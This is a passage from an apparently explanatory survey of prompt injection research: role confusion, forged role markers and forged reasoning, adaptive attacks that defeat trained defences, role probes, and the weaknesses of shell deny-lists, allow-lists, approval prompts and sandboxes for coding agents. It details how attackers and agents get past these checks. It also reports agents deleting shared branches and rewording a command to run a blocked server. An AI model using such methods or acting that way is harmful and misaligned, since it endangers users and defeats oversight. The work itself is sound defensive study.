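All the results so far come from attacks that Zhan and colleagues wrote before applying the defence. When they used an automated search to adapt the attack to the defence, it regained most of its lost success. With the defence, the highest direct-harm rate was 92.2% on Llama-3.1 (98.0% without it), 81.2% on Qwen3-8B (85.7% without), 70.4% on GLM-4.5 (72.0% without) and 72.6% on Seed-OSS-36B (84.8% without).

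The defence still blocked every reserved token, but it gave only about 2 to 12 points of protection. In the fixed test, it had appeared to give nearly 60 points on three of the models, so a developer who ran only that test would have badly overestimated its effect.

Nasr and colleagues argue that we should expect this. Many defences learn from a collection of known attacks, and the public test sets are small enough to overfit. In most of machine learning, an overfitted system is still somewhat useful on similar inputs, but in security an attacker can choose an input that is not similar. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to StruQ's trained model, the attacks succeeded in every case they tried. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time against another trained model, MetaSecAlign, while the attacks Nasr and colleagues found by search succeeded 96% of the time.

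A defence may still be breakable even if an automated search fails to break it. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 people. On a subset of scenarios that both groups attacked, the search succeeded in 69% and the people collectively succeeded in all of them. Tests can therefore show that a defence is broken, but not that it is safe against other attackers.

The same thing happens with more recent models. In September 2026, Anthropic published results for two versions of Gray Swan's attacking tool on the same 40 coding scenarios. Against Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning on and no extra safeguards, the older version succeeded in 0.3% of attempts. The newer one, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 19.47%. Anthropic regards the newer test as harsher than real conditions because the tool practises on the scenarios it is scored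 on. That is a good reason to expect a lower rate in real use, but it doesn't make 0.3% a reliable estimate, since the older tool had practised on those scenarios too.

Fixed attacks are now much less useful for testing the strongest models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, November 2026) dates this change to mid-2025 and reports that attacks carried over from a public competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The paper's automated attacker could still reliably make models follow instructions in tool results. The researchers gave it harmless goals, such as an unrelated but innocent tool call, so that a model could not pass the test just by detecting a dangerous action. Every model's resistance dropped as the attacker became more capable.

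### Why a small remaining rate matters

Suppose a defence brings the success rate down to p per attempt, and attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt independently has a p = 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of n = 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. It reaches 50% at 69 attempts. Filing tickets is free, so a 1% success rate is poor protection if the shop lets a customer file 100 tickets and a single success is enough to leak the private records.

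Attempts are often not independent, usually because the attack's success rate varies widely between cases. If an attack always works in one of 100 scenarios and never works in the other 99, its average success rate is 1%. Making 100 attempts on one randomly chosen scenario still gives only a 1% chance of success, because repetition adds nothing. This partly applies to the 39.7% that remained on Llama-3.1, since with random sampling off, repeating a case would usually give the same result.

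Successes cluster like this in Anthropic's figures. The older Gray Swan tool made 200 attempts on each of the 40 scenarios. If every attempt against Claude Sonnet 5 had carried the same independent 0.3% chance of success, about 18 scenarios would have seen at least one success, but only 7 did.

The benefit of repeating an attack also depends on whether the attacker changes the prompt between attempts. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) reports a small test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very weak model by current standards, in which repeated attempts were close to independent. The most effective type of attack worked about half the time, which gave an attacker who varied the prompt an estimated 99.6% chance of succeeding within ten attempts. The estimate was 93.6% for an attacker who sent the same prompt each time.

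The formula can also underestimate the risk when attackers learn from their failures, because p then rises over successive attempts. But attackers don't always improve. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a 2026 paper on detecting misuse, an attacking model had ten turns to persuade another model to break its safety rules and could see the results of its earlier turns. In the first experiments, it did no better than ten independent repeats of its opening attempt. The attacker in the support ticket example may get even less feedback, since a failed injection might produce only an ordinary reply about a late delivery.

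## Why do models obey injected text that contains no real role token?

Even if the tokenizer encodes every role marker in a ticket as ordinary text, the model may still mistake the customer's words for a request from the support worker. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models infer who wrote a piece of text largely from how it sounds, and give it the authority of the role it sounds like.

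An injection could also succeed without role confusion, if a model correctly identifies an instruction as coming from a web page and follows it anyway. The output would be the same in both cases, so Ye and colleagues looked inside the model for signs of which role it assigns to each token.

### Reading a role from inside the model

At each layer, a model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read some property from that list. For each role r, it multiplies the hidden state h by a list of weights wᵣ, adds a constant bᵣ, and turns the scores into probabilities:

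P(r | h) = exp(wᵣ · h + bᵣ) / Σₛ exp(wₛ · h + bₛ)

The sum runs over all the roles. Researchers fit the weights on tokens whose roles they know. A probe that only takes weighted sums can't do much computation itself, so if it predicts the role well, the model has probably already computed the role.

Ye and colleagues trained the probe on passages of web text, wrapping each one in the markers of five roles in turn: system, user, assistant, tool and the model's own reasoning. The five copies contain the same words, so the probe can only learn the effect of the markers. In ordinary conversations, a user's message has user markers and also reads like a user's message, so a probe could learn to detect either.

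They then applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening, using OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. With the correct markers, the probe gave the reasoning text an average 85% probability of being the model's own reasoning, compared with 3% for the user's text and 5% for the assistant's replies. With all the markers removed, the reasoning text still scored 83%. With the whole conversation inside user markers, the reasoning text scored 85%, and its probability of being user text was only 2%.

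A single conversation is weak evidence, but a larger test gave a similar result. Ye and colleagues moved the users' messages in 200 real conversations inside tool markers, where injected text sits in an indirect injection. Across four models, the probes still gave these messages a 76% to 88% probability of being user text and at most a 20% probability of being tool output.

Ye and colleagues conclude that the role boundary "does not exist in latent space" (the model's internal representations). A linear probe can't establish a claim that strong, because the model may also record the real markers in a part of the hidden state that the probe doesn't read. The results do show that style strongly activates the same internal signal as a marker, and that the real marker often fails to override the effect of style.

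### From confusion to obedience

Ye and colleagues tested whether this signal affects behaviour by having another model write forged reasoning, a passage that justified a harmful request in the target model's reasoning style, and attaching it to the request. They tried this with 313 harmful requests on six OpenAI models. The forged reasoning raised the attack success rate from at most 4% on every model to between 17% and 52% on the three GPT-5 models and above 80% on the other three.

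The quality of the argument hardly mattered. Absurd justifications, such as one based on the colour of the user's shirt, worked 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones. Rephrasing the same arguments in a different style cut success from 61% to 10%, and the average probability that they were the model's own reasoning fell from 79% to 29%. If the models had been weighing the arguments, quality would probably have mattered more than style.

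Ye and colleagues also tested an agent summarising a web page that contained a command to send a private file to an outside server. The command was fixed, but it was framed in one of 212 ways, some of which stated that it came from the user. The researchers measured how strongly the probe classed the command itself, not the framing, as user text, and compared this score with how often the attack succeeded in 1,000 attempts. The attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest scores and 70% of the time in the group with the highest.

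This is a correlation, and a framing that makes a command look like the user's could also make it persuasive in some other way. But higher scores still predicted success among framings that claimed the same role, so the claimed role alone doesn't explain the result. Ye and colleagues probed four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models may differ.

For the shop, the experiment means that a plain sentence attributing the next few lines to the support worker could have some of the same effect as a forged marker. A filter that looks for marker strings would miss this sentence because it contains none.

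### Models use both content and structure

In October 2026, Edelman and colleagues distinguished two cues that an attack can use to impersonate the user: content, which is the style and sense of a message, and structure, which is the text around it that appears to show where the message starts and who sent it. Role spoofing is their term for an attack that uses either cue or both.

One experiment tested separately whether content and forged markers could mislead models about who sent a message. The models were shown a conversation and asked whether a quoted snippet came from a tool. In one version, several real messages were pasted into a single message, so that the content suggested the wrong sender but no markers did. In the other, the messages contained random web text and forged markers. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever fooled by content but failed on the forged markers, while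 OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was fooled more often by content. The results changed with the wording of the question, so they don't support a firm ranking of models.

Edelman and colleagues then combined both cues in an attack on AgentDojo's office tasks. For each model, they drew more than 100 random pairs of a user's task and an attacker's task. In the control runs, the user asked for the user's task and then the attacker's task. In the injection runs, the user asked only for the user's task, and a tool result contained a fake continuation of the conversation in which the user asked for the attacker's task.

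| Model | Control: the user asks | Injection: a tool result asks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 103.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63.1% |

The ratio is the injection rate divided by the control rate. GPT-5.4 carried out 47.8% of the injected tasks and 49.8% of tasks the user really asked for, so impersonating the user worked almost as well as a real request. Opus 5's ratio is above 100%, but the excess is within the margin of error.

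The ratio measures how well a model tells senders apart, while the injection rate measures how often an attack succeeds. Opus 5 has the worst ratio in the table but the second-lowest injection rate, because it also carried out the fewest of these tasks for real users.

Edelman and colleagues allowed unescaped text in tool results, an advantage that many real attackers lack. The tokenizer still encoded forged markers as ordinary text, but the line breaks and quotation marks survived, so the fake conversation kept its layout. AgentDojo normally writes tool results in YAML, a data format that escapes such characters. With YAML, the ratio for GPT-5.4 was 86.6%, and the attack did not work on Opus 5. When Edelman and colleagues switched to JSON, also with line breaks and quotation marks escaped, the ratios were 82.6% for GPT-5.4 and 83.6% for Opus 5. Escaping therefore helps somewhat, but its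 protection may not carry over to another format.

### Why training against one cue leaves the other open

A developer could train a model on tool results that sound like a user, and reward it for ignoring them. The model can learn to do this by paying less attention to style and more to markers. But it can learn either to trust only reserved tokens or to trust anything that looks like a marker. If the training data contains no forged markers, both rules give the right answer on every example.

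Edelman and colleagues make this exact with a small two-layer model that they constructed by hand. To find the sender, it looks for the most recent role name that follows a message start. Its score for each role name includes the term

s_real + η · s_fake

where s_real is close to 1 if a reserved token comes just before the name, s_fake is close to 1 if an imitation does, and η, between 0 and 1, sets how far the model trusts imitations. Without imitations in the data, s_fake is always 0, so η has no effect on any output. Training then has no reason to push η towards 0.

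They also trained small models from scratch. In the first stage, a tenth of the conversations had markers made of ordinary text, similar to the chat logs and forum threads in the web data that real models are trained on. The second stage taught the models to converse, using reserved tokens as markers. After this stage, user-like content fooled the models, but forged markers alone did not. A third stage trained them to resist misleading content. They learned to do so, but forged markers now fooled them, and an attack that combined both cues worked almost as well as before.

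The same thing happened with Qwen3.5-27B, a full-sized open-weight model. Edelman and colleagues fine-tuned one copy against misleading content and another against forged markers, then asked each who had sent a message. None of the test injections had appeared in training.

| Test | Original model, correct | Trained on content, correct | Trained on markers, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No injection | 100% | 100% | 100% |
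| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forged Qwen markers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Other forged markers | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Each copy learned to handle the kind of injection it was trained on perfectly, but learned almost nothing about the other kind. Training on both would presumably help with both, and Edelman and colleagues accept that future models may be trained to resist these attacks completely. But they worry that adding more examples doesn't guarantee that the model learns to trust only reserved tokens, so some other imitation may still work.

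### Why reserved tokens mattered more in open-weight models

These results seem to conflict with the fixed-text experiment by Zhan and colleagues, in which encoding forged markers as ordinary text greatly reduced attack success on three of four open-weight models. Edelman and colleagues used only ordinary text, and their attack did about as well as a real user on some commercial models.

Zhan and colleagues measured how much an attack loses without reserved tokens by comparing it with the same attack that had them. Edelman and colleagues instead compared an attack without reserved tokens with a genuine request, which shows how effective the attack still is. An attack can lose much of its effect when the tokens are removed and still compare well with a genuine request.

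The attacks also differed. Zhan and colleagues forged a system message, while Edelman and colleagues imitated the next few turns of the conversation, including a request that sounded like the user's, so content and structure pointed to the same sender. They believe the weaker results without reserved tokens came from how the attack was implemented. That is plausible, but the studies also used different models, and nobody has run both attacks on the same model.

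Another experiment by Zhan and colleagues helps to explain how ordinary text can work in place of a reserved token. A model first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. Zhan and colleagues kept the forged reserved tokens but replaced their vectors. On Llama-3.1, the attack succeeded 98.2% of the time with the original vectors, 58.4% with the average of the vectors for the marker's ordinary pieces, and 98.4% with the vector of the nearest ordinary token. On Qwen3-8B, neither replacement made the attack succeed more often than splitting the marker did.

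So on Llama-3.1, at least one ordinary token is close enough to the reserved token to have the same effect. An attacker can't edit vectors directly but can type ordinary tokens, and the automated search that regained most of the attack's lost success found such neighbours on three of the four models. Blocking these tokens would also block part of the tokenizer's normal vocabulary.

### Training models to keep the channels apart

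StruQ trains a model to ignore instructions in the data section of the prompt. SecAlign, a later method, trains the model on two responses to the same injected prompt, one that answers the user and one that obeys the injection, so that it prefers the first. Meta SecAlign applies this approach to an openly released model. Adaptive attacks have since succeeded against both StruQ and Meta SecAlign almost every time.

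Edelman and colleagues' results suggest one reason. A model can score well in training by learning any rule that fits the examples, including one that fails against a new attack. Zhan and colleagues propose running their fixed-text comparison on models trained this way, to see whether the training weakened the effect of a forged reserved token or only the model's response to familiar cues.

Ye and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that current models resist injection by memorising what attacks look like, and that this has a drawback even when it works. If a model guards against data theft by treating uploads as suspect, that includes the uploads its user asks for. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 are a partial counterexample, since they carried out about a third fewer tasks when the request was injected than when the user made it. That difference could mean that they identified the sender,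 or only that they recognised the look of a forged conversation.

Other researchers have redesigned models so that every token carries a role label or each role has its own stream of text. Edelman and colleagues note that these designs improved resistance to prompt injection in their developers' tests, but that the tests did not include forged markers.

DefensiveTokens needs less compute than full training and leaves the model's existing parameters unchanged. It adds a few new tokens to the vocabulary and optimises only their vectors, so that the model is less likely to follow injected instructions when these tokens precede the prompt. An operator can leave them out when the input is trustworthy. Zhan and colleagues' vector replacements make it plausible that a few vectors could change a model's behaviour this much. But the optimisation still relies on sample injections, so it could leave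 the same kind of gap as full training, and an operator should test it separately with misleading content and with forged markers.

### Removing instructions from tool results

CommandSans removes instructions from a tool result before the model reads it. A classifier flags each token that belongs to an instruction aimed at an AI system, and software deletes the flagged tokens. The model still receives the rest of the text, so a customer whose support ticket contained both a real complaint and an injection would still get an answer.

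This approach doesn't depend on the model's ability to track roles, but the classifier has to recognise an instruction however the attacker phrases it. A forged conversation might be hard to label, because parts of it are statements about what the user and assistant have already said. The classifier also has to leave harmless instructions alone, such as a ticket that asks the shop to cancel an order, because the assistant needs to include them in the summary.

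Rewriting tool results is a related option, but a rephrasing experiment suggests its limits. Rephrasing worked against forged reasoning because reasoning has a recognisable style. Ye and colleagues did not use it on injected user commands, since users have no uniform style to remove.

### Role probes as detectors

The serving software tracks which message each token came from. If a probe indicates that the model is processing part of a tool result as user text, the software can flag the mismatch before the model acts. Ye and colleagues left open whether their probes could be used this way, and Edelman and colleagues built a similar detector.

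The first detection method was to ask the model directly who had sent a passage. On Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, this caught the injection in all 1,000 test conversations, with no false alarms in 1,000 clean ones. When the injection included a sentence telling the model to attribute everything to tools, detection fell to 0% on Gemma and 25% on Qwen.

That sentence did not affect the probe, because a probe reads the model's hidden states instead of its answer. Edelman and colleagues trained their probes on fake conversations with genuine role markers but random tokens in place of words. Random tokens have no style or meaning, so the probe could learn only how the model represents a role. The detector scores a tool message by its highest-scoring token, so an attacker cannot hide an injection among harmless text.

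The probes caught more than 99% of the test injections that had fooled the model at least once in eight runs, with no false positives. They outperformed both probes trained on actual injections and the best of more than 100 probes trained on isolated messages using Ye and colleagues' method.

There were no false positives in the 2,156 clean test runs and conversations, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.14%, or 14 false alarms in 10,000 conversations. The rate could be higher for support tickets, because customers write them in the style of a user and sometimes paste in a chat with the shop's bot.

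The probes are also limited to detecting impersonation. If a model correctly identifies an instruction as coming from a tool and follows it anyway, there is no mismatch to flag. The tests used a fixed set of injections, so they don't show how well the probes would work against an attacker who searches for text that evades them. Running a probe also requires access to the model's hidden states, which most customers of hosted models don't have. Anthropic already uses linear probes to flag injected instructions for Opus 5, according to Edelman and colleagues.

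### Rates that developers report

Developers' own tests of frontier models show much lower success rates. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, the safety report published with the model in June 2026, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks in coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. Both rates come from tests with 200 attempts per scenario.

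In October 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). About one direct attack in 10,000 therefore succeeded, and about one indirect attack in 35. The indirect rate applies to a ticket. If attempts were independent, a customer would have about an even chance of at least one success in 24 attempts.

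Anthropic and OpenAI both released newer models in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026; *GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026), so the rates for Fable 5 and GPT-6 Sol are slightly out of date.

The figures of 0.41% for Fable 5 and 29.7% for Opus 5 don't show a seventyfold difference between the models, because only the second comes from Edelman and colleagues' test. One test used coding tasks and the other office tasks. Edelman and colleagues also designed their attack to impersonate the user and let it keep its layout. A shop choosing a model for its support assistant would learn more from running its own test, with injections that arrive through the ticket form and in the format its MCP server returns.

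## Why do deny-lists of shell commands miss dangerous operations?

Some injections get past even well-trained models, so developers also check what a model tries to do. These checks matter a great deal for coding agents, which write and run software on a developer's computer. Suppose a developer at the shop gives an agent a support ticket that reports a bug. The agent reads the ticket and works through the shell, a program that runs typed commands. If the ticket contains an injection, the attacker may be able to make the agent run any command the developer could, including ones that delete files or print passwords.

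Most coding agents sort commands using three lists. The agent's software refuses commands that match the deny-list and runs those that match the allow-list. Every other command falls to the ask-list, where the user, or in some newer products a language model, decides whether to run it.

A command can match more than one list, so the order of checking matters. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, checks the deny rules first, then ask, then allow, and applies the first match, so a narrow allow rule can't make an exception to a broad deny rule. OpenAI's *Rules* describes the same ranking for its agent Codex, where the most restrictive match wins. Docker's agent also checks deny first, but it checks allow before ask. A command on both the allow and ask lists therefore runs immediately in Docker's agent but prompts the user in Claude Code, so a developer who copied rules from Claude Code to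 Docker's agent could lose some prompts without noticing.

### The case for a deny-list

A deny-list is ordinary software, so a persuasive ticket can't change which commands it blocks. It gives the same result for the same command every time, and a developer can read it and share it with colleagues. It also takes very little compute. In *CARE*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a list of 22 patterns that took 0.01 milliseconds per command and blocked none of 329 harmless commands.

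Agents also cause damage without any attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* mentions an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared code repository, and another that tried to restructure a production database. An agent that isn't trying to evade a deny-list will usually write a command in its most common form, which a rule is likely to match.

Deny-lists work best when the things to forbid are few and known. In Claude Code, a deny rule can name a whole tool, which removes it from the model's view. A developer can see every tool an MCP server offers and forbid the dangerous ones by name. But the shell is a single tool that gives access to hundreds of programs, each with its own options.

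An agent can get past a deny-list of shell commands even by accident. In *Agent Bypasses Denylist*, a July 2025 post on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user described adding a program to the deny-list to stop the agent from starting a server. The agent started it anyway by writing the command slightly differently. Liu and colleagues' 22 patterns never blocked a harmless command, but they caught only 38 of 220 dangerous ones.

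### One operation, many commands

Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, trace many of these misses to rules that test how a command is written, when the rule's author wants to prevent an operation. An operation is a change in the state of the system, and many different commands can produce the same change.

They define this precisely. A rule r takes a command c and its arguments a, and returns true if it blocks them. A deny-list L blocks the command if any of its rules does:

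L blocks (c, a) if r(c, a) = true for some rule r in L.

An operation is a function o from system states to system states. A command performs o if it takes the system from a state s to the state o(s). Reading a file counts as a change of state because it puts the file's contents in the program's output.

A deny-list fully blocks an operation if it blocks every command that performs the operation. If it blocks only some of those commands, it blocks the operation incompletely, and Chen and Lin call the list fragile. They don't count a list as fragile if it blocks none of the commands, since its author probably never meant to block the operation.

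One example is a real project's deny-list with six rules. Each rule stops one common program from printing the project's settings files, where developers often keep passwords and access keys. The list doesn't block any of the other programs on the same computer that can print those files without exploiting a software flaw, including some that people normally use for other tasks.

### What 1,709 real lists missed

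Chen and Lin collected 1,709 deny-lists from settings files on GitHub. Of these, 1,000 were for Claude Code, 573 for the open-source agent OpenCode and 136 for Codex. The lists had 13,332 rules in total, or about eight each.

To find the gaps, Chen and Lin had a language model read each program's documentation and propose ways to perform seven file operations. They tested each proposal on a dummy file in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer, and checked what had changed. For read operations, they put a random marker in the file and passed the proposal only if the marker appeared in the output. When a proposal failed, the model received the error and could revise the proposal up to five times. Chen and Lin then compared what unlisted commands could do with what each list blocked.

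The whole evaluation took three hours and cost $25 in model fees. An attacker could easily afford the same search and can often see the deny-list, because many projects publish their settings with their code.

Among the lists that block at least one command for a given operation, between 69.0% and 98.6% were fragile, depending on the operation. The same list can be fragile for reading and complete for changing permissions.

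A developer would have to add many commands to a fragile deny-list, as counted in the table, to close the gaps that Chen and Lin found.

| Operation | Fewest additions | Average | Most additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | 200 | 217 | 222 |
| Write to a file | 5 | 97 | 106 |
| Create a file | 63 | 98 | 180 |
| Delete a file | 38 | 54 | 58 |
| Copy a file | 27 | 39 | 40 |
| Change permissions | 1 | 3 | 13 |
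| Change owner or group | 7 | 11 | 12 |

The often-quoted average of 217 missed commands is for reading alone. Among the lists that failed to block reading completely, even the best missed 200 commands, so the few that succeeded probably didn't do it by naming programs one at a time. A broad pattern could block reading by matching any command that mentions the file.

Chen and Lin describe their results as a lower bound, because the model can't list every way to perform an operation. The percentages could also be higher on a developer's laptop, which often has more programs than the standard Debian Linux installation they tested. But their results could be too high because they assume that a list is meant to block every file operation its forbidden commands can perform. A rule against a programming language's interpreter, which runs scripts in that language, then counts as an attempt to block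 reading, writing and deletion, even if the rule's author only wanted to stop the agent from running unchecked scripts.

The study leaves out network operations, which would have required simulated servers, so it doesn't measure how well deny-lists stop exfiltration, often the main goal of an injection. It also provides little evidence about well-known projects. Fragility was somewhat less common among the most popular projects for four of the seven operations, but only 11 lists came from projects with at least 1,000 GitHub stars.

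### Why authors leave commands out

Chen and Lin tested three explanations for the gaps and concluded that two of them hold.

One reason is that people who write deny-lists can't include programs they have never heard of. Using installation statistics from Debian, Chen and Lin found that less popular programs were more likely to get past a list, especially for reading, writing and creating files. Popularity made almost no difference for deletion.

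The other is versatility. A program that does several jobs may be too useful to forbid, even if one of those jobs is dangerous. The 35 commands that could perform more than one of the seven operations got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for the 109 commands that could perform only one. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a command that can perform four operations has four chances to get past each list, so it would get past more lists even if no author had left it out on purpose.

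They rejected a third explanation, that people who write deny-lists overlook programs whose dangerous use is far from their apparent purpose. Among programs whose short community-written summary mentions an operation, 40.1% could get past a list, compared with 5.7% of the rest. But most programs whose summary doesn't mention reading files probably can't read files in a useful way, so that group was likely to have a low rate whatever the list writers overlooked. A better test would include only programs that can perform the operation and check which ones were on the lists.

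Dangerous commands that were left off a list because nobody knew about them are easy to add in principle, since a tool like Chen and Lin's can generate the missing entries. Programs with many uses are harder to handle, because a list that forbids every program that can read a file would leave the agent unable to work.

### The shell changes the command after the check

Chen and Lin assume that the filter matches its rules perfectly, but it can also miss a command that is on the list. A filter usually checks the text the model wrote, but the shell rewrites that text before running it, removing quotation marks, replacing variables with their values and expanding abbreviations. The command that runs can therefore look quite different from the one the filter approved.

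SecurityWeek's *Decades-Old Bash Tricks Expose AI Coding Agents to Supply Chain Attacks* reports that the security company Adversa AI tested eleven of the most popular open-source agents as of May 2026 and found a gap of this kind in ten. Liu and colleagues cite a similar flaw in how Claude Code versions before 1.0.93 checked whether a command only read data.

Agents now parse some shell syntax before applying their rules. Claude Code splits a compound command into its parts and applies deny rules to each part, including nested ones. It also strips certain wrappers, which are programs that do little except start another program. But a deny rule still doesn't match every way of starting the same program, and Anthropic's documentation warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program".

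Codex splits only simple chains of commands. If a script uses variables, wildcards or other advanced features, Codex treats the whole script as one command. OpenAI calls this conservative, which is true for allow rules, because allowing a harmless command doesn't allow a whole script that contains it. But it makes rules that forbid a program less safe, because Codex no longer checks that program as a separate command and the rule may not match. If it doesn't match, Codex has to rely on its sandbox to contain the script.

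### Judging the command in its final form

Liu and colleagues designed CARE to convert each command to a standard form before checking it. CARE unwraps the command, undoes quoting and decodes simple disguises without running anything. If a command contains strong signs of danger and CARE can't parse it, CARE refuses it.

It then calculates four scores between 0 and 1: k for the kind of program, f for the files it touches, m for matches with 139 known dangerous patterns, and g for suspicious grammar. The total is

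0.3k + 0.3f + 0.3m + 0.1g.

CARE allows the command if the total is below 0.15 and refuses it if the total is 0.35 or more. Between those totals, it refuses the command if any single piece of evidence is strong enough, and otherwise asks a language model to decide. A command with k = 0.6 and zeros elsewhere has a total of 0.18, so it might go to the model.

The table compares CARE with simpler guards. The first three columns of results come from 220 dangerous and 329 harmless commands. The last column gives the share of 600 commands that passed the guard and then ran successfully in a sandbox. A language model wrote these 600 commands when Liu and colleagues asked it to carry out attacks.

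| Guard | Dangerous commands caught | Harmless commands blocked | Average time | Attack commands that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0 ms | 74.83% |
| List of 22 patterns | 17.27% | 0% | 0.01 ms | 72.67% |
| Language model alone | 67.27% | 11.25% | 45.90 ms | 51.33% |
| CARE without a language model | 75.91% | 1.82% | 0.34 ms | 37.33% |
| CARE with a language model | 75.91% | 0.91% | 2.32 ms | 52.50% |

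CARE caught more than four times as many dangerous commands as the pattern list and was still fast. Its F1 score was 85.64%, compared with 29.46% for the list. F1 combines the share of dangerous commands caught with the share of blocked commands that were dangerous.

The language model cut the number of harmless commands that CARE blocked from six to three, but it also let through many attack commands that the fixed checks had flagged. Liu and colleagues suggest this happened partly because the same model had written the attacks. They recommend the version without a language model when preventing harm matters more than avoiding interruptions.

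Converting the command helps with the gap between inspected and executed text, but a list is still needed. CARE uses a hand-made catalogue to score the kind of program. When Liu and colleagues switched off that part, detection fell from 75.91% to 42.27%, a larger drop than for any other part they removed. A program missing from the catalogue is a problem for CARE, much as it is for a deny-list. They did not test CARE without the conversion step, so that step's contribution is unknown.

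The results also varied between collections of commands. On published exploit code, which tends to reuse well-known destructive commands, the simple pattern list had an F1 of 81.52% and CARE only 66.33%. On three other sets of harmless commands, CARE blocked between 8% and 13%. Liu and colleagues estimate that if 1% of commands were dangerous, then out of every 10,000 commands CARE would block about 76 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 90 harmless ones. CARE also judges each command separately, so it can miss an attack whose individual steps look harmless.

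### Allow-lists

If someone forgets to put a command on an allow-list, the agent refuses to run it or asks first, which is much safer than running a command that someone forgot to put on a deny-list. Cursor has moved toward allow-lists. Its current documentation, *Run Modes*, describes three modes, none of which has a deny-list. One runs everything, one runs only what is on an allow-list, and the default, Auto-review, combines an allow-list with a sandbox and a language model that reviews other calls.

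Cursor's documentation doesn't explain why Cursor removed the deny-list. In mid-2025, a user called positron complained in the Cursor forum thread *Executes commands without permission* that version 1.3.0 had run commands without asking, and someone replied that the deny-list was "being deprecated". Backslash Security, which had published ways around the list, says Cursor removed it because of those findings.

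Cursor's users can still describe what they want to block, but in plain English. For example, a user might write that every command that changes a certain cloud service needs approval, and the reviewing model applies that instruction. Because the instruction describes an operation rather than the spelling of a command, it could cover commands the user has never heard of. But it is less predictable than a list, and Cursor warns that the model can allow commands it should block and block commands it should allow.

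Allow-lists share some of the weaknesses of deny-lists. The software that checks a command against the list can still parse it incorrectly, and NVD's *CVE-2025-54131 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes a way to bypass Cursor's allow-list in versions before 1.3. Allowing a versatile program for a harmless job can also allow its dangerous uses.

Allowing an interpreter is the extreme case, since a script can do almost anything. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026. It says 5% allowed every command and another 43% had rules for interpreters, which it considers nearly equivalent.

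Anthropic responds by ignoring such rules in Claude Code's auto mode, where a language model approves or blocks actions in place of the user. This requires a list of programs that can run arbitrary code. Chen and Lin tested that list and found that it lacked a utility that is standard on every Unix-like system. Anthropic had already conceded that any such list "will inevitably be incomplete".

A broad allow rule can also remove sandbox protection. Cursor and Codex both run allow-listed commands outside their sandboxes.

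### Asking a person

Any command on neither list goes to the user for approval, so a careful developer could catch what the lists miss. But Anthropic found that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, rising to 97% by August 2026. Anthropic attributes this partly to approval fatigue, where people stop reading prompts after seeing many in a row.

Chen and Lin conclude that the ask-list has largely become a second allow-list, which leaves the deny-list as the main safeguard. A high acceptance rate alone doesn't prove this, because most commands are harmless and an attentive user would also accept nearly all of them.

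Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so developers may be more careful on real projects. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that auto mode does better than people. Still, the drop over a session is what we would expect from approval fatigue. Users seem to pay more attention to larger and rarer decisions, since they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval.

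Auto mode's classifier, the model that reviews actions, receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the results of those calls, which helps defend it against injection. Instructions injected into a ticket can mislead the agent, but they don't reach the classifier directly.

The classifier can still be wrong about what the user wanted. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user intended. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

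Anthropic also commissioned a test of 72 injection scenarios, each attempted ten times, and no attack succeeded against three of its models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the classifier works, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. The attacks had also been developed against an older model, so they were not tailored to the defence.

### Limiting effects with a sandbox

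A sandbox restricts what a command can do, however the command is written. When a program tries to open a forbidden file, the operating system blocks it. The *Sandboxing* documentation for Zed, another code editor, recommends sandboxes over permission rules for complicated scripts, whose effects are hard to judge from their text. In Chen and Lin's terms, a sandbox tests the operation itself. One restriction on a settings file covers the 200 or more programs that could read it and any programs they start, as Anthropic explains.

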